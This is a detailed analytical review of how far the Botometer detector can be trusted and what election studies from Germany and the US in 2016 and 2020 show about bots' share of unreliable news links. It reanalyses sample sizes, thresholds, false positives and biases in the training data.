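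The threshold of 0.76 came from Keller and Klinger's *Social Bots in Election Campaigns* (2019). They scored the Twitter followers of seven German parties and reported that the share of social bots rose from 7.1% of 638,674 followers before the 2017 campaign to 9.9% of 838,026 (about 83,000 accounts) during it. They also found that the most popular and most active of these accounts used few political hashtags and almost none about German politics. That would be odd for bots built to influence a German election, but not for a random collection of people.

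Gallwitz and Kreil tried to repeat the study in May 2019. They found 521,991 followers who had posted at least once, and 270,572 of them scored above 0.76. The share of "bots" had apparently risen to 51.8% in the 20 months since the federal election. At the more common threshold of 0.5, it would have been 67%.

Gallwitz and Kreil then sorted the flagged accounts by score and examined every 2,500th one by hand, 109 in all. They checked the posts, the replies, the timing and the apps that had sent the tweets, and concluded that none of the accounts was a bot. More than a fifth had posted only once. Gallwitz and Kreil found that Botometer reliably gave a new account with a single tweet a score close to the maximum. One of the flagged followers was a woman who had asked Microsoft for help with her account in 2017 and never received an answer. Many others had been silent for months or years.

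A method that gives 9.9% in one year and 51.8% in another, for much the same population at the same threshold, is clearly not measuring bots. Gallwitz and Kreil's count doesn't show that the original 9.9% was entirely wrong, though. They probably used a later version of Botometer than Keller and Klinger did, which could explain part of the rise. The followers had also had 20 more months to lose interest in Twitter.

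The correction formula supports the same conclusion. With a recall of 20% and a false positive rate of 2.5%, Keller and Klinger's 9.9% would mean that 42% of the followers were bots, and the 51.8% would mean 282%, which is impossible. The error rates for politicians and hand-labelled accounts evidently don't apply to people who follow a party and rarely post.

Gallwitz and Kreil conclude that the best estimate of the number of bots among the followers is zero, but a sample of 109 is too small to support such an exact figure. If the sample was effectively random, finding no bots in it is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with up to 2.7% of the flagged accounts being bots, or about 7,300. They also didn't examine any accounts that scored below the threshold.

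### Accounts that do post

Accounts that share links are not silent, so the party followers are a poor guide to studies of unreliable news links. A second check by Gallwitz and Kreil is more relevant. It used a list from Dunn and colleagues, who had studied tweets about vaccines from 2017 to 2019 and counted bots among the accounts that posted them, using a Botometer threshold of 0.5. Gallwitz and Kreil say no other team was willing to share its list. Botometer had flagged 197,971 of the 5.1 million accounts, or 3.9%, far below the 67% of party followers it flagged at the same threshold. Gallwitz and Kreil attribute the difference to the absence of inactive accounts.

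A sample of every 1,500th flagged account contained 132 accounts, of which eleven no longer existed. Five of the remaining 121 were judged to use some automation: a doctor who used a service to tweet about hospitals, a Dutch feed of research jobs, an account that posted articles about pit bulls, another that posted travel news, and a bot that retweeted everything with the hashtag #GreenEnergy. None was spreading criticism of vaccines. The other 116 included a paediatrician in California, a public health officer in Kampala and the World Association for Medical Law. At least two people were on the list only because they had retweeted an appeal for a blood donor for a sick golden retriever, and the appeal mentioned vaccinations.

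Precision in this sample was therefore 5/121, or about 4%. If the same proportion holds for the whole list, Botometer wrongly flagged about 190,000 humans. Because it scored more than five million accounts, its false positive rate would still be only about 3.7%. Precision was low mainly because so few of the accounts were bots.

Gallwitz and Kreil also report checks by two other teams. L. He and colleagues examined 500 random accounts from a debate about face masks, and Poddar and colleagues examined the accounts that Botometer had flagged in a study of opinions on Covid vaccines.

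| Accounts studied | Flagged accounts checked by hand | Found to be automated |
|---|---|---|
| Followers of German parties | 109 | 0 |
| Posted about vaccines, 2017–2019 | 121 | 5 |
| Posted about face masks | 29 | 0 |
| Posted opinions on Covid vaccines | 68 | 1 |

Hand checks can miss bots. In the experiment mentioned earlier, social media users recognised only 24% of newer bots. If Gallwitz and Kreil had missed bots at the same rate, the five automated accounts they found in the vaccine sample would mean it contained about 21, and the detector's precision would be 17%. They probably did better, because they looked up the posting apps and traced many owners to employers and professional pages. An account traced to a surgeon with a hospital profile is unlikely to be a bot, but anonymous accounts that mostly retweet are harder to rule out as bots.

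Some of the 11 missing accounts may also have been bots, since Twitter suspends bots. If all 11 were, precision would rise to 16/132, or 12%. With any of these adjustments, most of the flagged accounts would still not be bots. But these figures all concern vaccines and masks, and a sample from the last week of an election could contain many more bots, which would raise precision.

### Is counting bots circular?

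Gallwitz and Kreil also have a theoretical objection. A classifier that makes as few mistakes as possible will label an account with features x as a bot only if

P(bot) × P(x | bot) > (1 − P(bot)) × P(x | human)

P(bot) is the share of bots in the population. When bots are rare, an account has to look much more like a bot than like a human before the label is justified. But researchers are trying to measure the share of bots, and choosing a threshold means assuming a value for it. Researchers who expect many bots can therefore pick a low threshold and find many. Those who keep the existing threshold implicitly assume that bots are as common in the new data as in the data Botometer's developers used. Gallwitz and Kreil acknowledge that this wouldn't matter if the scores of bots and humans hardly overlapped, but in practice they overlap a great deal.

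This is a good argument against publishing the share of accounts flagged as the share of bots, but researchers can still measure the share of bots without having to guess it first. They can fix a threshold, label a random sample of their own accounts by hand, calculate recall and the false positive rate, and use these to correct the flagged share. Epidemiologists do much the same when they use an imperfect medical test to estimate how common a disease is.

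In practice, measuring recall would require a large random sample. If 2% of accounts are bots, a sample of 1,000 would contain about 20, and at a recall of 20% Botometer would flag four of them. These numbers are too small to estimate recall reliably. Even with a larger sample, the result would depend on how well the labellers recognised bots.

Researchers at the Pew Research Center examined some of their accounts by hand and chose the threshold, 0.43, that kept both false positives and false negatives low in their own data. They estimated that suspected bots had posted 66% of 1.2 million links to popular websites in the summer of 2017. The links went to sites of every kind, so the figure doesn't measure the bots' share of links to unreliable news. Several readers then looked up their own accounts and found them classified as bots. Stefan Wojcik, one of the researchers, replied that the threshold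 was meant to give an accurate average, not to judge individual accounts.

That defence is reasonable if the errors cancel out, as they do at 3% in the table above. But Pew reported a share of links, and a threshold that balances errors across accounts may not balance them across links. Pew's result hardly changed when it removed verified accounts, many of which belonged to news organisations. Pew also found that Twitter later suspended suspected bots at higher rates than other accounts. This suggests the scores give some information about which accounts are bots, although Twitter also suspends human users for abuse.

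### What the defenders say

In their tutorial, Yang and colleagues accept several of the criticisms, including that Botometer can struggle with inactive accounts and with accounts unlike those in its training data. But they object to the critics' conclusions, arguing that picking small groups of accounts with many false positives can make any detector look useless. They ask critics to publish their hand-labelled accounts so that developers can use them to improve the tools.

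This criticism can be made of the tests with known accounts. Gallwitz and Kreil found in 2019 that Botometer flagged 12% of Nobel laureates, 17.7% of Reuters journalists and 35.9% of the staff of the German news agency dpa. They had earlier counted 60 false alarms among 515 members of the German parliament, in *The Social Bot Fairy Tale* (Tagesspiegel Background). Cresci and colleagues reply that public figures' accounts are unrepresentative because social media teams usually manage them. They are right that these percentages can't be applied to Twitter as a whole. But the 109 party followers and the 121 people who posted about vaccines were not public figures, and Gallwitz and Kreil took them at regular intervals from lists of flagged accounts, so nobody could have chosen them for being false positives.

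Yang and colleagues also defend Botometer by saying that it had improved. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser agree that version 4 was better overall than the version they tested, though they thought it was still weak in languages other than English and that it was unclear which kinds of bot it was meant to find. There is little independent evidence on version 4. Gallwitz and Kreil report that in May 2022 it still gave both of Joe Biden's presidential accounts 3.8 out of 5 (equivalent to 0.76) and still gave high scores to inactive accounts, although the website now displayed a warning about them. Nobody can fairly repeat Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's test on version 4, because its training data include a set called "kaiser" with 875 bots and 499 politicians, apparently taken from their study.

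Cresci and colleagues also object to Gallwitz and Kreil's definition of a bot. Gallwitz and Kreil say they have yet to see a credible example of a malicious social bot, which they define as an automated account that pretends to be human and is run by "some sinister actor" to manipulate opinion. Few accounts could be shown to fit that definition, because researchers can't see who runs an account or why. Botometer's developers built it to detect automation, whatever its purpose. By that standard, it correctly flagged the job feed and the #GreenEnergy account, even though Gallwitz and Kreil say they did not find a single social bot.

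According to Cresci and colleagues, Gallwitz and Kreil changed their criteria as they went along, leaving suspended accounts out of one analysis and treating them as human in another. Cresci and colleagues also object that Gallwitz and Kreil counted accounts as human even if they had cross-posted through other apps. This could matter in the party sample, where Gallwitz and Kreil describe a local party branch and another user who had shared posts from Facebook or Instagram, and six people who had tweeted their scores from mobile games. If all eight counted as bots because they were partly automated, precision would rise from zero to 7%. The claim that there were no bots therefore depends on the definition, but even the broader definition doesn't support the estimate of 83,000.

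Cresci and colleagues list six misconceptions about the field. Some are too optimistic, such as the belief that bot detection is a solved problem or that one detector can find every kind of bot. The last is that all research on social bots is flawed and its results useless. They respond that platforms have removed accounts that researchers had identified as malicious bots, in some cases independently of the researchers. These cases are good evidence that malicious bots exist. But they don't show that counting every account above a threshold gives the right number of bots, and most estimates of bots' share of election traffic depend on such counts.

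### Training data that are too easy

Botometer does badly on new accounts, even though its AUC on labelled ones was 0.99. One explanation comes from Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023), in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*. They found that very simple rules could separate the bots from the humans in most of the public collections of labelled accounts that researchers use to train and test detectors.

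In cresci-2017, one of the most widely used collections, a single yes/no question classified 98% of accounts correctly, compared with almost 100% for the best neural network. One question that worked was whether the account had ever tweeted the word "earthquake". The humans in the collection came from an earlier project on natural disasters, whose researchers had contacted people who tweeted that word. In another collection, from 2020, checking only whether Twitter had verified the account classified 82% correctly. Its creators had started from well-known users and automatically labelled verified accounts as human.

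A detector trained on such data can score very well by learning how researchers collected the accounts. To test whether it would also learn about bots in general, Hays and colleagues trained a random forest on all the collections except one and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for ten collections. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bots and the share of humans classified correctly, so guessing gives 0.5. The results were between 0.52 and 0.57 in six of the ten tests and between 0.77 and 0.84 in the best three. They think the best three scored higher because those collections shared accounts with the others or came from the same research group.

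Their forest used at most four numbers about each account, such as its follower and tweet counts, whereas Botometer uses more than a thousand. A full detector might transfer better, although they got similar results when they let the forest use every feature that two collections had in common.

Cresci and colleagues call the comparison with the best detectors unfair, because Hays and colleagues trained their simple rules on the same narrow collections and tested only supervised detectors, leaving out methods that look for groups of accounts. Hays and colleagues, however, built the rules to expose problems in the data and state that nobody should use them to detect bots.

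Cresci and colleagues are more convincing when they say that peculiar data are unavoidable. Bots from the same network naturally resemble one another, and no researcher can take a random sample of all bots when most operators are hiding. But this can't explain the earthquake question, because the word "earthquake" identified the human accounts rather than the bots.

Detectors often disagree with one another, so using several does not solve these problems. Hays and colleagues cite a study by Martini and colleagues (2021) that compared three detection methods on five political discussions and found that they disagreed significantly about which accounts were bots. Two researchers could therefore study the same election with published methods and describe the behaviour of largely different accounts. Even when detectors agree, they may be wrong, since detectors trained on the same collections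 are likely to make the same mistakes.

### Opponents look like bots

Detectors learn from human labels, and Hays and colleagues cite evidence that labellers are systematically more likely to think an account is a bot if they disagree with its opinions. Gallwitz and Kreil also cite a paper on this bias, "Disagree? You Must be a Bot!" by Wischnewski and colleagues.

If most labellers in an election study opposed a candidate, this bias would lead them to wrongly label more of that candidate's supporters as bots. A detector trained on their labels might then flag more accounts on that side as bots, and the labellers who checked its results might well agree. Researchers can reduce the problem by using labellers with different political views, or by showing labellers only the timing and source of posts.

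Records from Botometer's website show which accounts people suspect of being bots without being asked to label any. In *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?*, Elmas (2026), who works at the Indiana University lab that runs Botometer, analysed requests from September 2020 to June 2023. Excluding bulk requests, which came mostly from researchers and programs, left about 1.2 million checks of 834,749 accounts.

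Political accounts and accounts that promoted products or cryptocurrency were more common among the accounts people checked than in a large sample of Twitter users. Hashtags such as #resist and #maga were typical of the checked profiles. K-pop fans were under-represented, although many of them post constantly, repeat each other and use pseudonyms, as people often imagine bots do. The checked accounts had a median age of almost four years, compared with two in the sample. Automatically generated names ending in a string of digits were only slightly more common among the checked accounts (9.6%) than in the sample (8.8%).

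This fits the idea that people suspect accounts because of what they argue for, but there are other explanations. Botometer's users may see more politics than K-pop, and the site was mostly known to English speakers. We also can't tell from a request why somebody made it.

Botometer's scores gave little support to most suspicions. The median score was 0.35, and only 16.5% of the accounts scored 0.8 or more. Suspicion was a better sign of a bot when several people shared it. Elmas identified 801 accounts that at least five users had checked on the same day, and their median score was 0.63. Twitter or X had suspended 22.3% of them by August 2026, compared with an estimated 12.9% of checked accounts overall. However, Elon Musk's account had the most users checking it in a single day, with 217 in August 2022, when he was in a legal dispute with Twitter over how many of its accounts were bots.

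This suspicion has had some effect on Botometer's training data, which include 519 accounts that its developers labelled by hand after users reported them as wrongly scored. The developers labelled these accounts only because users had chosen to look them up.

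## Tracing links in the 2016 US election

The estimate that bots posted 31% of unreliable news links comes from the 2016 US presidential campaign and the months after it. Shao and colleagues labelled the accounts with Botometer, so the detector's errors carry over into their results. But they had an unusually complete record of the links, and they studied both how many links bots posted and how they posted them. Other researchers studied the same campaign with different data and different bot detection methods.

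### Collecting the links

Shao and colleagues used Hoaxy, a system built in their own lab, to index articles from low-credibility sites and collect posts linking to them from Twitter's filtered stream. Between mid-May 2016 and the end of March 2017, it recorded 389,569 articles from 120 sites and 13,617,425 posts linking to those articles. The posts stayed well below the stream's limit of 1% of all traffic, so the team received every public post with these links rather than a sample.

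The researchers took the 120 sites from lists compiled by news organisations, fact-checkers and other experts. They kept satirical sites such as *The Onion*, because readers sometimes mistake satire for news. Members of the team also checked two samples of 50 articles and could confirm fewer than 15% as accurate. The rest included satire and claims that the checkers couldn't verify either way, so not all of them were false.

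The data are less complete for the campaign. Hoaxy followed only about 70 of the sites before the election and added the others, including Breitbart, in mid-December 2016. Bovet and Makse (2019), in *Influence of fake news in Twitter during the 2016 US presidential election*, counted 1.8 million posts with links to Breitbart in the five months before the vote. None of these are in Shao and colleagues' data, which also include almost five months of posts from after the election, so the 31% is not strictly a figure for the campaign.

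Most of the articles got little attention, while a few spread widely. One fabricated story, which accused Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman of taking part in an occult ritual, appeared four days before the election and drew more than 30,000 posts. The more popular an article was, the more its posts were concentrated in a few accounts. Some accounts posted the same article hundreds or even thousands of times, which is hard to explain without automation.

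### The sample behind the 31%

Shao and colleagues did not score all the accounts that had posted the 13.6 million links. They drew a random sample of 1,000 accounts that had shared at least one low-credibility article. Twitter had suspended some of these, and others had gone private or disappeared, which left 915 to score. In the supplement, Shao and colleagues give the counts:

| | All 915 accounts | 54 likely bots | Bots' share |
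|---|---|---|---|
| Posts with low-credibility articles | 11,656 | 3,587 | 31% |
| Different low-credibility articles | 7,726 | 2,608 | 34% |
| Posts with fact-checks | 598 | 4 | 0.7% |

The 31% therefore comes from 54 accounts with a bot score above 0.5. They averaged 66 links each, while the other 861 accounts averaged about nine.

Shao and colleagues give no margin of error for either percentage. For the share of accounts (54 of 915, or 5.9%), a 95% interval of roughly 4.5% to 7.6% can be calculated from the counts. The share of posts is much less certain, because it depends on how unevenly the 54 accounts posted, which the paper doesn't report. If one of them had posted 1,000 of the 3,587 links, a sample without it would have given 24% instead of 31%, and a sample with two such accounts would have given 36%.

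A random sample could easily miss the most active accounts. The paper's figures imply that about 1.35 million accounts posted the links, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain, on average, fewer than one of the 1,000 most active accounts, and about half of such samples would contain none. The accounts in Shao and colleagues' sample posted an average of 12.7 links, compared with about ten in the full data, so it may have included slightly more heavy posters than usual.

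The 85 accounts without a score add to the uncertainty. Twitter suspends bots more often than people, so bots were probably more common among the missing accounts. If half of the 85 were bots, the bots' share of accounts would rise from 6% to almost 10%. Their share of posts would also rise, but calculating by how much would require knowing what the missing accounts posted.

Botometer also mistakes some people for bots. At the same threshold of 0.5, it wrongly flagged about 3.7% of the people who posted about vaccines. At that rate, about 33 of the 54 likely bots would be people. If those people posted as much as the real bots, the bots' share of posts would fall to 12%. This is only an illustration, because the vaccine data came from a different population and probably a different version of Botometer. But it suggests that Botometer could have wrongly attributed half of the flagged posts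 to bots.

Botometer also misses bots. The table below shows how the share changes with both kinds of mistake. The rows give the share of the 3,587 flagged posts that came from people, and the columns give the share of the other 8,069 posts that came from bots.

| Flagged posts that came from people | No missed bot posts | 10% missed | 20% missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 38% | 45% |
| A quarter | 23% | 30% | 37% |
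| Half | 15% | 22% | 29% |

If very active people wrote a quarter of the flagged posts and Botometer missed no bots, the bots' share would be 23%. If those people wrote half of the flagged posts, it would be 15%. But missed bots could offset these errors, and the data don't show which kind of error was more common.

The estimate is also sensitive to the threshold. In a separate analysis, Shao and colleagues counted low-credibility posts from August to October 2016 by likely bots that gave a US state as their location. They found 1,135,816 such posts at a threshold of 0.4, 793,909 at 0.5 and 588,751 at 0.6. Raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 cut the count almost in half. If the 31% changed in the same proportion, it would be about 44% at 0.4 and 23% at 0.6.

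### The most active sharers

Shao and colleagues also ranked all the accounts by the number of low-credibility links they had posted and took the top 1,000. They call these accounts "super-spreaders", although the ranking did not consider how often others retweeted them. Botometer could score 961 of the accounts. It labelled 33% of those as bots, more than five times the share in the random sample, and the rest as human.

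The team tested whether Botometer simply gives high scores to accounts that post a lot. Across 11,190 other accounts, the correlation between bot score and number of tweets was −0.007, effectively zero, which rules out a simple bias. But few ordinary Twitter users share partisan news all day, so this test doesn't measure how often Botometer misclassifies the people who do.

The team repeated the comparison using only the 65 sites that appeared on at least three lists, and again found much higher bot scores among the most active sharers than in a random sample. The most active sharers were also more likely to be bots under every other definition of "most active" and every other threshold the team tried. These checks support the claim that bots were over-represented among heavy sharers, but they don't make the 31% figure more exact.

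### What the likely bots did

To study timing, Shao and colleagues took the 1,000 most widely shared low-credibility articles and gave bot scores to a sample of 60,000 accounts that had posted them. They divided the hour after each article's first post into intervals and found that likely bots were more common in the first few seconds than later. They suggest that the bots helped the articles go viral by exposing many people to them early.

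At least part of this pattern has a simpler explanation. Sites and their fans often run feeds that post each new article automatically, and no person can find, read and share an article within seconds. The analysis also covers only articles that spread widely. If bots were just as quick to post the thousands that didn't, their speed would explain little about why some articles spread.

Shao and colleagues divided the accounts that mentioned or replied to somebody into three groups by bot score, leaving out mentions of the form "via @site", which credit a source. The accounts in the highest-scoring group, which were the most likely to be bots, tended to mention users with the most followers. One account mentioned Donald Trump in 19 posts, all linking to the same false claim that illegal immigrants had cast three million votes. The researchers think bot operators hoped that famous users would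 pass the links on, but a mention isn't evidence that Trump read or shared the post.

Likely bots claimed to be in Montana, Maine and Wisconsin more often than expected from the general traffic, but they didn't favour swing states. If anything, they were slightly more active in states where the race was less close.

The evidence on retweets bears more directly on influence. People did most of the retweeting of low-credibility links, and they retweeted likely bots almost as much as they retweeted other people. This held whether the team counted accounts as human below a Botometer score of 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6. It suggests that users didn't notice, or didn't mind, that a link came from a bot. But Botometer had probably mislabelled some people as bots, and users who retweeted those accounts were right to treat them as human.

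Shao and colleagues also compared the number of posts by bots and by people for each article. Among low-credibility articles, those with more bot posts had disproportionately more human posts. For example, an article with 10 bot posts might have 20 human posts, while one with 40 might have 160. The team sees this as a sign that bots amplify such articles, because the pattern did not appear for fact-checks.

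Shao and colleagues found that likely bots posted a smaller share of the more popular low-credibility articles. The example shows the same pattern, with the bots' share falling from 33% for the less popular article to 20% for the more popular one. We would expect this if bots caused people to share articles, but also if people shared certain headlines for their own reasons while a limited number of bots posted everything. Vosoughi and colleagues, who studied stories that fact-checkers had examined, argue that bots alone do not explain the success of false news.

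### Removing accounts one by one

Shao and colleagues also tested how much of the spread would disappear without certain accounts. They built a network of 227,363 accounts that had retweeted low-credibility links, or whose posts of such links had been retweeted, between 16 May and 7 November 2016. Each connection joins a retweeter to the author of the original post and is weighted by the number of retweets between the two.

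They then removed accounts one at a time, along with all their connections, and measured how many retweets and how many different articles were left. Suppose Ann posts a link, Ben and Carla retweet it, and Dan retweets it after seeing Carla's retweet. Twitter records all three as retweets of Ann. Removing Ann therefore erases three retweets, while removing Carla erases only her own, even though Dan found the link through her.

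The team repeated the test, removing accounts in different orders. Removing the accounts that others had retweeted most did the most damage to the network, and these influential accounts were unlikely to be bots. Removing accounts in order of bot score was the second-best way to reduce the number of different articles, and it also worked well for reducing retweets once about 10% of the accounts were gone. Removing the accounts that retweeted most was less efficient at reducing the number of articles. An earlier version of the analysis, on a network of 630,368 accounts, gave much the same ranking.

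Shao and colleagues conclude that removing the small percentage of accounts most likely to be bots could virtually eliminate the spread of these links. That seems too strong. Removing 10% of the network means removing almost 23,000 accounts. If bots were about as common there as in the random sample, at 6%, the last 9,000 or so accounts removed would have scored below 0.5, which the team counts as human. The test also assumes that nobody would have found the article elsewhere. If Ann had never posted the link, Ben might still have retweeted it from somebody else or copied it from the site.

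### Which apps posted the links

Bovet and Makse used a method that did not depend on Botometer. They collected 171 million English-language posts from 1 June to election day that named Clinton or Trump. Of these, 30.7 million linked to a news site. They sorted the sites using OpenSources (a list compiled by media researchers) and two websites that rate political bias. They labelled sites "fake news" if they invented stories or promoted conspiracy theories, and "extremely biased" if they distorted facts or relied on propaganda. Sites in these two categories received 25% of the news links, but only 12% of the users who shared news had linked to them.

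The study estimated automation by checking which app had sent each post. It counted Twitter's own website and phone apps as official and everything else as unofficial, including home-made bots and newsrooms' scheduling tools.

| Type of site, with an example | Share of news links | Sent by unofficial apps | Posts per user of such apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news (Gateway Pundit) | 10% | 19% | 80 |
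| Extremely biased, right (Breitbart) | 13% | 9% | 37 |
| Right (Fox News) | 13% | 11% | 25 |
| Leaning right (*Wall Street Journal*) | 3% | 18% | 11 |
| Centre (CNN) | 21% | 20% | 27 |
| Leaning left (*New York Times*) | 24% | 14% | 19 |
| Left (HuffPost) | 14% | 14% | 17 |
| Extremely biased, left (Daily News Bin) | 2% | 6% | 11 |

By this measure, links to fake news were about as automated as links to CNN and similar sites. Links to extremely biased sites were less automated than either. Unofficial apps sent about 13% of the links to fake and extremely biased sites combined, compared with about 17% of the links to centre and left-leaning sites.

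Bovet and Makse nevertheless conclude that bots played a larger role in spreading fake news, because each user of an unofficial app posted far more of it. Their average of 80 posts per user is three times that for centre sites. But 80 posts in just over five months is one every two days, which plenty of people could manage by hand, though some accounts must have been much busier than the average. The higher average shows that fake news came from fewer, more active users of these apps, but not that the apps sent more of it.

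The method counts posts from professional publishing tools as automated. CNN posted links to its own site mainly through one of these, Sprinklr, so some of the automation at centre sites was ordinary newsroom work. The method would also miss a bot that controls Twitter's website through a browser, because its posts would count as coming from an official client. Bovet and Makse say their method was fairly accurate when they compared it with Botometer, but it labelled many more posts as automated than Botometer did.

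They also identified the leading spreaders of each type of news, using a measure that combines how many different users retweeted an account with how widely others retweeted the accounts further along the chain. Twitter had verified 24 of the top 25 spreaders of centre news, and most belonged to news outlets or journalists. Of the top 25 spreaders of fake news, only seven were verified, 16 were not, and two had disappeared.

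Across all types of news, the accounts of 28 leading spreaders had disappeared, mostly those that spread fake and extremely biased news. These accounts had posted a median of 2,224 times, compared with two for all users, and 21 had used an unofficial app. Some may well have been bots.

A deceptive account named "Annabelle Trump" used a photograph from a Western clothing catalogue and retweeted more different users than any other account in the fake-news network. Most of its posts came from Twitter's own website, which suggested to Bovet and Makse that a real person ran it rather than a bot.

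Finally, they compared the timing of posts by the top 100 spreaders of each type of news with that of posts by each candidate's supporters, in 15-minute steps. They excluded supporters' posts from unofficial apps. A rise of one standard deviation in Trump supporters' activity tended to come before a rise of 0.10 standard deviations in the fake-news spreaders' activity. The effect in the opposite direction was only 0.009. The top fake-news spreaders therefore seem to have followed Trump supporters more than they led them. However, an outside event, such as a television debate, could have prompted both groups to post at slightly different times.

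### Bots' share of all election posts

Two other estimates from 2016 are often cited beside the 31%, but they cover election posts of every kind, most of which had no link to an unreliable site. For *Social bots distort the 2016 U.S. Presidential election online discussion*, Bessi and Ferrara (2016) used hashtags and keywords about the candidates and debates to collect 20.7 million posts by almost 2.8 million accounts between 16 September and 21 October. They estimated that about 400,000 bots made up 15% of these accounts and posted 19% of the messages.

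Bessi and Ferrara scored only the 50,000 most active of the 2.8 million accounts, using an early version of Botometer with a threshold of 0.5. It labelled 7,183 of them as bots, 40,163 as human and the rest as undecided. The likely bots had posted 2.33 million tweets. Bessi and Ferrara then assumed that bots were as common among the remaining accounts as among those they had scored.

Most of the estimated 400,000 bots come from that assumption, since nobody scored about 393,000 of them. On these figures, the unscored accounts would have posted about 1.5 million times, or roughly four times each in a month, which is strangely little for propaganda bots. Accounts actually labelled as bots produced 11% of the posts, not 19%. Some of the less active accounts may also have been bots, but the study doesn't show how many.

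Their results also show that activity alone is not a reliable sign of automation. Among the 50,000 most active accounts, likely bots posted 324 times on average and likely humans 256 times. During the debates, human posts rose much more than bot posts, reaching 60,000 to 80,000 an hour while bots peaked at about 10,000. People replied to other people far more than to bots, but they retweeted both about as readily, as in Shao and colleagues' data.

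*Bots and Automation over Twitter during the U.S. Election* (Kollanyi, Howard and Woolley, 2016) applied the simple rule of 50 posts a day to 18.9 million posts with election hashtags from 1 to 9 November. Only 4,160 of the 3.7 million accounts posted at least 450 times in those nine days, but they produced 17.9% of the posts. Such accounts had produced a higher share around the three debates, at 23% to 27%. Kollanyi and colleagues attribute the fall partly to the longer sample, which included the day after the election, when many of these accounts went quiet.

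The 20 most active accounts averaged more than 1,300 posts a day, about one a minute around the clock, so software must have been involved. The top 100 averaged 500 a day, but the other 4,060 averaged only about 80. Kollanyi and colleagues think that probably not all the accounts were bots.

The highly active accounts wrote 23% of the posts that used only pro-Trump hashtags, 14% of those with only pro-Clinton hashtags and 4% of those with only neutral ones. They posted about five pro-Trump messages for every pro-Clinton one. Much of this imbalance reflected the wider conversation, since the ratio among all accounts was almost three to one.

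On election day the group also lost some posts when it reached the 1% limit of Twitter's stream. According to *Political polarization of news media and influencers on Twitter*, which compares the 2016 and 2020 elections, Twitter acknowledged that its 1% stream was not a random sample.

The 19% and 17.9% figures are close mostly by coincidence. The first is extrapolated from bot scores, while the second counts both people and bots who post a lot. They also cover different weeks and hashtags.

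In *Junk News and Bots during the U.S. Election*, the Oxford group (Howard, Bolsover and colleagues, 2017) examined 138,686 election posts from 1 to 11 November by users who gave a location in Michigan. They sorted 24,783 links by source. Of these, 6,469 led to "junk news", their term for extreme, conspiratorial or false material presented as news, and 6,408 led to professional news organisations.

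None of the Michigan accounts reached the group's threshold for automation, 50 posts a day, and only 2% of the apps used to send the posts were known sources of bots. Users in the sample still shared as much junk as professional news, which shows that unreliable links can be very common without highly automated accounts. The group points out that people are more likely than bots to state where they live, so the sample probably contains fewer bots than the national traffic. Some bots could also have stayed below the threshold by posting less often.

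### Bots post reliable news too

If bots posted 31% of links to unreliable sites, they may have favored those sites, or they may have posted about 31% of all news links. Shao and colleagues compared low-credibility links with fact-checks and found that their 54 likely bots had posted only four fact-checks. But they had drawn the sample from accounts that shared low-credibility articles, so it could not have included a bot that posted only fact-checks or only headlines from the *New York Times*.

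The Pew Research Center's *Bots in the Twittersphere* is therefore a useful comparison. Wojcik, Messing and colleagues (2018) examined links to 2,315 popular websites that English-language users posted between 27 July and 11 September 2017. Of these sites, 925 covered news and current events. Suspected bots posted 66% of the 379,841 links to the news sites, and 57% of the links to news sites with political content. The 500 most active suspected bots posted 22% of the news links, while the 500 most active humans posted 6%. The Pew team did not judge whether the content was true or measure how many people saw or clicked on the links.

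The table sets out what each study counted.

| Study | What it counted | Dates | How it identified bots | Bots' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | Links to low-credibility sites | May 2016 – March 2017 | Botometer score above 0.5 | 31% |
| Bovet and Makse | Links to fake-news sites | June – November 2016 | Post sent by an unofficial app | 19% |
| Bessi and Ferrara | All posts with election terms | September – October 2016 | Botometer score above 0.5, extrapolated | 19% |
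| Kollanyi and colleagues | All posts with election hashtags | 1–9 November 2016 | At least 50 posts a day | 18% |
| Wojcik and colleagues | Links to popular news sites | July – September 2017 | Botometer score of at least 0.43 | 66% |

The first and last rows together do not show that bots were less involved in unreliable news than in news generally. Pew's lower threshold counts more accounts as bots, and its data come from the summer after the election. The two populations also look very different. Wojcik and colleagues classed about 43% of their accounts as bots, compared with 6% in the sample of accounts that shared low-credibility articles. We calculated the 43% (roughly 60,000 of 140,545 accounts) from the number of accounts that Twitter later suspended.

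Part of that gap may come from real differences between the accounts. Organisations that want traffic use software to post links to popular sites all day, whereas many people share only one dubious article. In a small check, the Pew team labelled 100 of its accounts by hand and found that a threshold of 0.37 worked best, with 82% precision and 86% recall. This is far better than Botometer did on people who posted about vaccines, as we would expect where bots are common.

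Comparisons within a single study avoid most of these problems because the researchers apply the same method to every link. Bovet and Makse found similar levels of automation for fake news and centre news. Wojcik and colleagues found that suspected bots had posted 57% to 66% of the links to political sites with centrist or mixed audiences, compared with 41% for sites with mostly liberal audiences and 44% for sites with mostly conservative ones. A site's audience is not a measure of its reliability, though many unreliable political sites have strongly partisan readers.

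Shao and colleagues found some evidence that bots promoted low-credibility sites more than other sites. For each of the most popular low-credibility sites, they calculated the median bot score of the 100 accounts that had posted its links most often. The score for beforeitsnews.com was especially high, and several other low-credibility sites also had many likely bots among their main promoters. Satirical and fact-checking sites had fewer. A preliminary analysis suggested that mainstream news sites also lacked the same systematic support from bots, but Shao and colleagues say this needs further study.

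A fair test would compare the bots' share of links to unreliable sites with their share of links to reliable ones, using links from the same weeks and the same bot detector and threshold for all accounts. If bots posted 31% of the unreliable links and 10% of the reliable ones, they would favour unreliable news. If they posted 31% of both, removing the bots would reduce the number of unreliable links but not their proportion of all the news links on Twitter.

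## Other elections and other countries

Most studies of bots in elections other than the 2016 US campaign measure either whether bots or people are posting or how reliable the links are. Only a few connect the two, so there are far more estimates of bots' share of the election discussion than of their share of its unreliable news links.

### The 2020 US election

Pratelli, Saracco and colleagues (2023), in *Swinging in the States*, compared reliable and unreliable links from the last week of the 2020 presidential campaign. They collected 3.3 million English-language posts that named Joe Biden or Donald Trump and one of eight states, four of them swing states. The posts contained almost 400,000 links. They rated the links with NewsGuard and scored the accounts with BotometerLite.

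They ranked the accounts by bot score instead of choosing a single threshold. They classed the top tenth, with scores of at least 0.45, as bots and the bottom tenth, with scores of 0.04 or less, as human, and left out the other 80%. Bots posted 73.7% of the two groups' 20,627 unreliable links and 62.9% of their 23,036 reliable ones.

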